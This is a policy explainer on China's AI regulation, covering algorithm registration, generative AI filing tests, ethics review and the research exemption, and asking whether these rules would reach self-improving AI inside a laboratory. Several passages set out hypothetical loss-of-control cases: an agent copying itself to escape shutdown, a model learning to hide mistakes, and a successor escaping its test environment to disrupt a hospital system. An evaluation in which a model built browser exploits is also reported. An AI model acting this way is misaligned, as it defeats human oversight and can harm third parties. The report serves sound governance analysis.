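# How China regulates frontier AI and would regulate self-improving AI

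## What is self-improving AI, and who makes AI rules in China?

Self-improving AI is AI that does some or all of the work of building better AI. China has no law on self-improving AI and no general AI law. Its government regulates AI through narrower instruments, chiefly registration and filing duties, technical standards, industrial plans and export rules. Officials wrote most of these for services the public uses, such as chatbots and recommendation feeds. In September 2026, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a non-binding official document, named recursive self-improvement as a trend to watch. How far the older instruments could apply to self-improving AI depends on a few technical distinctions and on which Chinese bodies can give orders to whom.

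### The technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in a composite of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators find this figure convenient because they can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The European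 Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. Self-improvement would make compute a worse guide to a model's capability, because a system that discovers more efficient training methods could produce a stronger successor with the same compute.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did this with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Publication could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's computers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out, and the company cannot recall the copies.

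An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, under limited human direction. Chinese guidelines of May 2026 define agents as autonomous systems capable of perception, memory, decision-making and execution, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. For example, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave a hacking task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model worked autonomously, studying security patches that had not yet reached users, and built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

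Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. For example, a laboratory might use an unreleased model to debug the training code for its next one. Outsiders may never learn of this use.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. The industry already treats it as a skill to measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it among the domains of its benchmark, next to chip design and cybersecurity. But people use the phrase for arrangements that differ widely in how much of the work humans still do, so it helps to separate three degrees.

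1. AI writes code for researchers. A scientist decides to test a new way of filtering training data and asks a model to write the program. The scientist chooses the question, reads the code and judges the result.
2. AI runs experiments under supervision. An agent proposes forty variants of a training method, launches small runs, discards the failures and writes up the rest. People approve the computing budget and decide which findings go into the next model.
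3. AI designs and trains its successor with little human input. The system picks the architecture, the data and the training targets, runs the training and evaluates the outcome. People may see only the finished model.

The work that people must still do limits how much AI can speed up a project. If that work is a fifth of the project, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole project at most five times faster. Without that human work, the remaining limits are chips, electricity and the time a training run needs. The people doing the work might also notice that something has gone wrong, which is why the third degree worries safety researchers much more than the first.

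They fear loss of control there, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside servers to escape a shutdown. A less dramatic and perhaps more likely example is a laboratory whose agents produce so much research code that the staff approve it without reading it, and after a few generations of models nobody can explain what the newest one learned to pursue.

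### Who decides

The Communist Party sets direction in China through its top leadership and commissions of senior leaders, while ministries and agencies write nearly all of the detailed rules. The fullest recent account of this system is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Sheehan says real power lies with the Party, which works through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. He also warns that outsiders understand the turf wars poorly and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

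The leadership hopes AI will help with deflation and an ageing population, but fears it could weaken the leadership's control of information and threaten jobs. It also fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Pursuing the benefits can conflict with avoiding the risks. The leadership can act on either aim without a statute because all the bodies below it take its orders.

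The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations and the large development plans, including the AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes national laws. It put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview from Legal 500. The Communist Party takes precedence over the State Council. For example, the Party's Central Committee approved the State Council's 2026 legislative plan before the State Council issued it, according to DLA Piper.

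The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for anyone who offers an AI service to the public. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of the past five years, its main aim in AI rules was to keep generated and recommended content within existing political limits. In roughly the last two years, Sheehan finds, CAC and its subordinate bodies have widened their attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber attacks and the practical risks of agents. CAC runs algorithm registration and model filing, which some services must complete before launch. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against providers that had skipped the filing or failed to label AI-generated content.

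TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, formally belongs to China's standards administration but works under CAC's guidance. It wrote the safety framework, and its new working group on AI safety is now drafting standards based on the framework's list of risks. TC260 cannot fine companies or shut them down, so its influence comes from defining "safe" in terms that inspectors can check.

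The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, wants growth and wide adoption. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders were alarmed by the gap with the United States and apparently asked NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this role, but since mid-2023 NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations. Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination works. NDRC also steers money and computing infrastructure, and it can stop deals. In April 2026 it blocked an American technology company's purchase of Manus, an agent start-up with Chinese founders. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment review to unwind a cross-border AI transaction.

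NDRC shares that review with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), according to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*. MOFCOM also administers controls on technology exports and is concerned with what leaves the country and on what terms.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants factories, telecoms firms and software companies to use AI. It co-signs CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. In spring 2026, MIIT and ten other departments also introduced trial measures on AI ethics review. Organisations must set up internal ethics committees and may have to send high-risk projects to outside experts.

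The Ministry of Science and Technology once led AI policy. It coordinated the 2017 plan, in which CAC played only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Since a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission and is tasked with helping China overcome technological "chokepoints". It now influences AI mainly through research funding and advice, and has little direct part in domestic regulation. Its advice could matter more for self-improving AI than this limited role suggests, because the ministry briefs the leadership on where AI is heading.

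The Ministry of State Security, the main intelligence service, wants to protect secrets and find vulnerabilities, and it takes part in testing AI for cyber risks. It does not license AI, and its coercive powers are for security investigations. It has recently become more vocal about AI. In June 2026 it warned the public about "AI relay stations", intermediaries that pool access to several models, according to MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026). In September its minister, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

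None of these bodies clearly has authority over a system that improves itself inside a laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. CAC has kept the lead so far, partly by broadening its remit. A model that the public never uses would test that lead, because it raises hardly any questions about content but several about research policy, industry and national security.

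### The ladder of legal force

The titles of Chinese rules can mislead foreign readers, because whether a text is binding depends on who issued it and in what form. "Interim measures" are fully binding, for example, while a "framework" with detailed instructions may not bind anyone.

| Rung | Issuing body | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over the rungs below | Cybersecurity Law |
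| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding nationwide | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental measures | CAC, MIIT and other agencies | Binding, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Binding in its field | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Voluntary | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
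| Guidelines and frameworks | TC260 or government departments | No legal force of their own | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |

Most AI-specific duties are in departmental measures, the third level of the hierarchy. National law so far provides little more than a foundation. An article on AI was added to the Cybersecurity Law and took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but places no detailed duties on companies. Departmental measures rely on higher laws for their penalties. Besides imposing fines, the authorities can suspend a service, withdraw a business licence, or block and blacklist a provider.

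The bottom two rungs matter more than their legal status suggests. Binding measures tend to state duties broadly, for example that training data must be lawful and content safe, but officials who have to judge a real product need something more exact. Recommended standards provide that detail, and according to Legal 500, regulators and industry refer to them widely when assessing compliance. GB/T 45654-2025 also includes guidance on how to file with the authorities. A company may in principle ignore a voluntary standard, but few would choose to, because they would then have to persuade the filing office another way.

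Non-binding texts also tend to gain more formal status over time. TC260 first issued its security requirements for generative AI as a technical document, and the standards administration later published a recommended national standard under the same title. The safety framework has likewise led to standards. Within four months of the first version's release in 2024, TC260 had drafted an outline of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after the second version was released, the committee was seeking organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

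Labelling was an easy case, though, because CAC had already required labels on some synthetic media since 2023. The 2025 version of the framework lists nearly thirty risks, and political control of content has driven most of the binding rules to date. Mentioning loss of control or self-improvement makes a later rule on either easier to write, but it doesn't make one likely.

### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

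On a broad measure, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American one at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude model had matched Kimi's score 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

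The gap also depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. It scored 67% on one test of work in a computer terminal, the best of any model, but only 34% on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an older figure of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but it used different benchmarks, so the two numbers do not show a trend.

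All of these comparisons cover publicly available models. Laboratories in either country may be using stronger ones internally, and self-improvement would start with those. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in models. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%. AI agents need chips to run experiments, so a Chinese laboratory with an equally good model could still improve it more slowly.

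## How do algorithm registration and generative AI filing work?

In China, regulators check a chatbot before the public can use it. The developer registers its algorithm with CAC, submits the model for testing of its answers, and displays a filing number once the service passes. CAC and its partner ministries built this system through five sets of departmental measures between 2022 and 2026, mostly by adding duties to existing rules.

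### The five sets of rules

The provisions on recommendation algorithms came first, in March 2022. They apply to companies that use algorithms to choose or produce online information for people in mainland China, for example in news feeds, search engines and online shops. *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) sets out the main duties. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. They may not use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonable price, and they must offer minors a restricted mode with limits on content and time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the drafters also wanted to protect delivery riders, because dispatching algorithms had made their work more dangerous.

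Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. CAC had already used this phrase in a 2018 rule on security assessments, which covers services such as forums, blogs, chat groups, short-video apps and live streaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. A chatbot open to everyone will almost always count, since millions of people may ask it about politics or history, but software that inspects welds inside one car factory will not.

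The duty to register depends on a service's audience and its possible influence on that audience, not on the model's size, training compute or capabilities. Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* traces the same trigger through the later rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling. Officials first wrote the phrase with social media in mind, and it now determines which AI developers have to report to CAC.

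The penalties in the 2022 provisions are small. Where no other law applies, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop it from updating its content and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), according to a translation by Digital Policy Alert. Suspended updates would matter more to a large platform than the fine. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* that the draft named only CAC as an enforcer, while the final text added MIIT and other agencies.

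The provisions on deep synthesis followed in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Deepfakes were a major worry behind the rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, providers must watermark generated content and ensure that it doesn't violate people's rights to their own likeness or harm the "nation's image". They must also verify users' identities, and anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's consent.

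The deep synthesis provisions also extended algorithm registration to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* explains. A laboratory that only sells app developers access to its model may therefore have to register. The provisions set no fine of their own and refer to the penalties in other laws. If officials find a substantial security risk, they can make a company stop updating its content or accepting new users.

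The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, but exempt developers that do not offer their models to the public. Developers must use training data from lawful sources, respect copyright and obtain consent for personal information. The output must uphold "socialist core values" and must not discriminate. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for example through further training, and report it. Services that meet the public opinion test need a security assessment as well as an algorithm registration. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The final text omits the fines proposed in the draft.

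The labelling rules of 1 September 2025 cover platforms and app stores as well as AI providers. A mandatory standard from China's market regulator and standards administration, *Labeling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the technical details. Explicit labels are ones people can see or hear, while implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata and identify the service that produced it. Platforms must read the metadata and tell viewers when a post is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. The penalties again come from other laws. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that in late 2025 CAC acted against missing labels of both kinds and against people who used AI to impersonate public figures in live-stream sales.

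The newest rules, in force since July 2026, cover human-like companion services, meaning AI that imitates a personality and engages users emotionally. CAC's December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also required a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft's penalties resembled those of the Interim Measures, with suspension as the heaviest.

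CAC enforces these rules largely through campaigns. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). The number of products was more than ten times the number of generative AI services that had completed model filing by then, so many small products must have skipped the procedure or ignored its conditions.

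### Three procedures with similar names

Chinese officials use *bei'an*, "putting on record", for both algorithm registration and model filing. They use *dengji*, "registration", for a lighter procedure that covers applications built on somebody else's filed model. English translations often mix up the three procedures.

| Procedure | What officials look at | Who handles it | Official count, 31 October 2026 |
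|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | A description of the algorithm and the company's own assessment of it | CAC | No running total |
| Model filing | The model's training data, answers and safeguards | Provincial office, then CAC | 1,245 services |
| Application registration | The application and the filed model it calls | Local office | 955 applications |

Algorithm registration mainly requires companies to disclose information about their algorithms. Under the 2022 provisions, a company must submit the details and a self-evaluation report within ten business days of starting its service, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). CAC then publishes a short version. It released the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

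Model filing comes before launch, and a company that fails cannot lawfully open the service to the public. It is probably called a filing rather than a licence partly because China's Administrative Licensing Law bars departmental measures, such as the Interim Measures, from creating new licences. Liu (2025), in *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Duty of Algorithmic Recommendation Providers*, finds that scholars dispute the legal nature of even the milder algorithm registration, and criticises the unclear limits on what companies must submit.

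A generative product normally needs both an algorithm registration and a generative AI filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026* and write that non-generative AI, such as a conventional ranking system, needs only the algorithm registration.

Application registration lets small companies skip the full test. Suppose a travel agency adds a trip planner to its app, and the planner calls a filed model through an API (a programming interface). The agency only needs to register the planner locally, because CAC has already examined the model. Beijing's internet regulator alone added 106 such applications in a notice of 19 November (*Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services*, 2026).

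Registration, the lighter route, is also growing faster than filing. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) shows that ten months later, filed services had risen by two thirds and registered applications had more than doubled. Beijing had 325 of the filed services by late October, about a quarter of the total, according to the Beijing Daily website's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included three that run on phones and one companion service. Foreign companies can also complete filing. Apple's phone AI was among seven on-device services in a July notice, according to Zhang's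 *Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026).

The number of registered algorithms is less clear, because CAC publishes them in batches. One batch of deep synthesis algorithms in August 2024 had 487 entries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. That is about eight times the number of filed services at the time, so most of the records presumably come from the algorithm lists. The numbers may now become easier to follow, because on 9 November 2026 CAC replaced its old algorithm registration website with a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, according to its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026).

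### The test behind model filing

The core of the test is a count of how many of a chatbot's answers break a written list of rules. TC260 supplied the list in February 2024, in a technical document numbered TC260-003, and GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard based on it, took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below come from the English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English versions of the title differ.)

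The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate socialist core values, among them incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information"
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy
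- two risks for sensitive uses such as medicine or critical infrastructure, namely answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no help

Developers then have to meet these minimum figures.

| What they check | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
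| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops developers from complying by having a model decline every question about China. Such a model would never say anything forbidden, but it would be of little use, and its obvious evasiveness might also embarrass officials. The bank of questions that the model must answer therefore has to cover China's political system, history, beliefs, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model's answers must be acceptable.

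Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they update every week. They use it to filter data and screen what people type. A user who keeps entering illegal content can lose access. For models that run on a phone, the library has to update whenever the phone is online.

The pass marks are less strict than they look, because they apply to all the risks together. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, a risk with 20 questions makes up only 1% of the total, so a model could answer all 20 badly and still score about 99%. The refusal test has the same weakness, because each risk needs only 20 of its 500 questions (4%) and the model may wrongly answer up to 5%. A reviewer who noticed such a pattern would surely object, but the model would still meet the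 pass marks.

Some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably helped keep the thresholds workable. CSET's editors doubt that the stricter provisions, such as those on personal information and copyright in training data, can be enforced while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

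### How a new chatbot gets approved

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has trained a new model and wants to offer it as a free chatbot. It can test the model internally without a filing. Its safety team samples the training data, writes the question banks and runs the tests. If only 87% of the answers are acceptable, the team trains the model further on examples of good answers and tests it again. The team also checks the development code for vulnerabilities and the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

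The laboratory then applies to the Shanghai office of CAC. The package normally contains an application form, the safety self-assessment with its test results, the user agreement, the rules for the people who label training data, the keyword list and the test questions. The laboratory also provides accounts so that officials can question the chatbot themselves. The officials may send the application back for more documents or a better model, and each round adds weeks.

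Once the Shanghai office is satisfied, it forwards the application to CAC in Beijing for final approval, according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, an article on the registry. CAC can test the model again. Applicants usually allow three to six months for the whole process, though no regulation sets a deadline. They can pursue the algorithm registration at the same time. Its timing is more predictable because CAC has thirty working days to decide once the documents are complete.

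After approval, CAC adds the chatbot to its public list. The laboratory must show the model's name and filing number prominently and label the chatbot's output. Other companies can then build on the model with only the application registration.

Six months later the laboratory has a better version. The standard requires it to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment in-house after important upgrades, and inspectors can ask to see the records. Such upgrades seem to rarely lead to a change in the official filing, though it is hard to know how often they do. CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change for only one of more than 1,200 services.

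### What the tests say about dangerous capabilities

The filing test mostly measures whether a chatbot says politically or socially unacceptable things. Political content and discrimination make up 17 of the 31 risks, and they are the only risks that the keyword library and refusal questions must cover. At the required minimums, they also account for 850 of the 1,130 test questions that the standard assigns to particular risks.

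The list does cover some dangerous requests. A chatbot that explained how to build a bomb would probably fail under terrorism, violence or "other content prohibited by laws", and a developer could put questions about nerve agents or computer viruses into its refusal bank. But those questions would test only whether the model refuses an ordinary request, not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. If the model's weights are open, users can often remove the refusals with further training.

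To measure a capability, testers have to give the model a real task and help it do its best. When Epoch AI's staff had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox, they learned something about its hacking skills that they could not have learned from a refusal rate. GB/T 45654-2025 does not require this kind of test for hacking, biological weapons, deception or autonomous AI research.

The omission is unlikely to be an oversight. TC260 told providers in TC260-003 to watch for long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. The passage also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test. The national standard that replaced TC260-003 has nothing equivalent in its requirements or risk list. TC260 has since covered such risks in its safety framework, which is not part of the filing test.

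A few of the standard's engineering rules could still help. Developers must keep the environment where they train models separate from the one where the models run, for example on different servers. The stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access, but this would also make it harder for a deployed agent to tamper with its successor's training. Inspectors check this separation during the assessment, but they do not check how much of the training work AI is doing, so a model could progress from fixing small scripts to designing its own training runs without any change in its score.

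## Would today's rules reach a system that improves itself inside a laboratory?

Today's rules would mostly not reach a self-improving system until the laboratory offered it to the public. China's main rules on generative AI exempt internal research, and the rules that do cover research mostly rely on laboratories to judge their own projects. Ethics review comes closest to filling the gap, because it applies before a project starts and can bring in outside experts.

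### The research exemption

The exemption is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures on generative AI services. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, translates the article as exempting companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI "but have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size without filing it, assessing its security or telling CAC about it. Because the exemption also covers use, it still holds when the laboratory stops studying the model and starts using it to write code.

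The drafters chose this exemption deliberately. Their first version covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, as PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains. The final text dropped "develops" and added the exemption. Some influential lawyers still defend that choice. The lead drafters of two scholarly proposals for an AI law wrote an article in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they argue that exempting research and open-source releases helps make China friendly to AI development, though they suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

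An unreleased model would fall outside the measures even if its developer already runs a public chatbot, because the article that contains the exemption also limits the measures to services offered to the public. Read literally, though, the exemption may not cover any research by a company that has already provided a public service. CAC could try that stricter reading if it wanted to inspect a laboratory, but it would be stretching the text.

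### Agents write the code and choose the experiments

Suppose the Shanghai laboratory from the filing example now runs a few hundred agents alongside its public chatbot. The agents write training code, choose experiments, generate data and help train a successor, which is ready in January. The laboratory uses the successor only internally for nine months, mostly to improve its agents, and launches it in October.

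The Interim Measures require nothing while the agents are writing code, but the laboratory does have to consider ethics review. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023) cover research that may create ethical risks for life and health, public order, the environment or sustainable development. MIIT and partner departments adopted further measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* shows that the AI measures apply to research and development as well as products, with no exception for models that stay inside a company.

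The project's leader must apply to the company's ethics committee and describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and emergency plans. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the company, and normally decides within 30 days. It considers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, whether there is a plan for continuous monitoring, and whether the logs make each stage traceable. These are sensible checks for a self-improving system. A committee that took them seriously could require a person to approve every large training run, or reject the project.

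The weak point is that the laboratory decides whether the project needs a review. Its staff assess the risk using the company's own method, and they might well conclude that an agent writing internal code threatens neither public order nor anyone's health. They would be right about an agent that fixes small scripts, but the measures set no threshold for how much of the research AI can take over before a review is needed.

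Once the agents choose the experiments, even an honest review can go out of date, because the committee approves a plan in advance and the agents may change direction every night. The 2023 measures treat work beyond the approved scope as a violation and require the project's leader to report any change in risk. But the leader has to notice a change to report it, and if one of two hundred overnight experiments rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, the leader may not notice for weeks, or ever.

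Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines. The comparison seems too generous, because a drug company needs a regulator's permission for clinical trials as well as an ethics committee's approval, while most AI projects need only the committee's approval. The penalties are also weak for a private company. Both sets of measures refer to other laws for penalties, and those in the Science and Technology Progress Law include recovering public research money and barring offenders from publicly funded projects, which would deter a university more than a laboratory with private investors.

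The ethics review system is also new. MIIT started a pilot programme in selected provinces in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Two state-backed institutes plan standards on how to assess risks and what skills reviewers need, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Until those standards exist, two committees could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same agents.

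### Would outside experts review the successor?

For some projects, the company's committee cannot have the last word. The 2023 measures list seven kinds of research that also need a review by government-appointed experts, and the 2026 measures repeat the three that concern AI:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness
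- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

A laboratory with a listed project must apply to the local authorities, who assemble at least five experts and normally reply within 30 days. If the project is approved, the laboratory must also enter it in a national database and report on it every year. This process is the clearest legal way for officials to learn about a model before its release.

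The agents might fall under the third category. They are certainly autonomous, but the drafters probably had self-driving cars and medical devices in mind, and a laboratory would argue that a computing cluster poses no risk to anyone's health. A determined official could reply that the Chinese text, quoted in a China Electronics News guide to the measures, refers to "safety, personal health and other risks", and that *anquan*, the word translated here as "safety", also means security. An agent with access to the company's model weights and the internet would surely raise security risks.

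The successor fits the second category better. The list covers the development of models that can influence public opinion, and a general-purpose model that writes fluent Chinese has that ability before anyone outside the company uses it. On this reading, most frontier language models in China need expert review while they are still in development.

However, the 2026 measures contain a waiver to save companies from proving the same thing twice. A project may not need expert review if it is subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and those procedures include ethical requirements. The waiver doesn't require the filing to come first, so the laboratory could ask in January to skip the expert review because it will file the model in October. The successor might then do nine months of research before any official examined it.

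MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology can change the list without new legislation. If they added "AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research", for example, the Shanghai project would clearly need expert review. They would also have to narrow the waiver, or the new entry might achieve little.

### Agents generate the training data

China's data and network security laws have no general exemption for AI research. According to Legal 500, they apply to AI where it involves personal information, important data, network security or data processing. If the agents turn customers' conversations into training examples, the Personal Information Protection Law requires the laboratory to have consent or another legal basis, even though the successor is unreleased. That law barely applies if the agents invent and solve a million mathematics problems. The Data Security Law still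 requires the laboratory to protect that data from theft and tampering, but does not require it to check whether the problems teach the successor something undesirable.

When people label data, Article 8 of the Interim Measures requires providers to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check the results. If agents do the labelling, these duties no longer apply. Article 7, which covers the sources and quality of training data, applies only once the laboratory offers the model as a service.

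Article 20, the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the government will do. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers, so the Shanghai laboratory could not violate it.

The law's older provisions are more demanding. Companies must protect their networks, prepare for emergencies and keep network logs for at least six months. These duties cover the laboratory's internal systems, and the logs might help investigators reconstruct what the agents did. But the successor stays internal for nine months, so by the October launch the laboratory could lawfully have deleted the network logs from the successor's training. The ethics measures call for traceable logs but set no retention period.

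### Nine months of internal use

Between January and October, the laboratory does not have to put the successor through a chatbot test or make a filing for it. Its ethics committee must normally check an approved project at least every 12 months, or every six months if the project is on the expert review list. If the project is not on that list, the successor could work for all nine months between two routine checks and might help build several further models.

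An accident could alert officials sooner. Suppose that in June the successor escapes its test environment and disables a hospital's booking system. Under CAC's reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, companies have only hours to report serious cases. AI Safety in China describes TC260's guide to AI emergencies, under which companies should notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide has four levels of severity and covers data leaks and model tampering, but it is written for service providers and does not mention loss of control. If the successor had merely copied itself to a forgotten server inside the company, staff might treat this as a technical fault and tell nobody.

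The hospital could also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 articles on AI disputes, which is not new legislation but guides judges throughout China. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that ordinary fault liability is now the default, so a victim generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, and whether the company could have foreseen and controlled the risk. The AI itself is never liable. A laboratory that left hundreds of agents unsupervised for months might well lose, but most of the evidence the hospital would need is inside the laboratory. Courts may require developers to produce their training records in copyright cases, but Zhao describes no similar rule for accidents.

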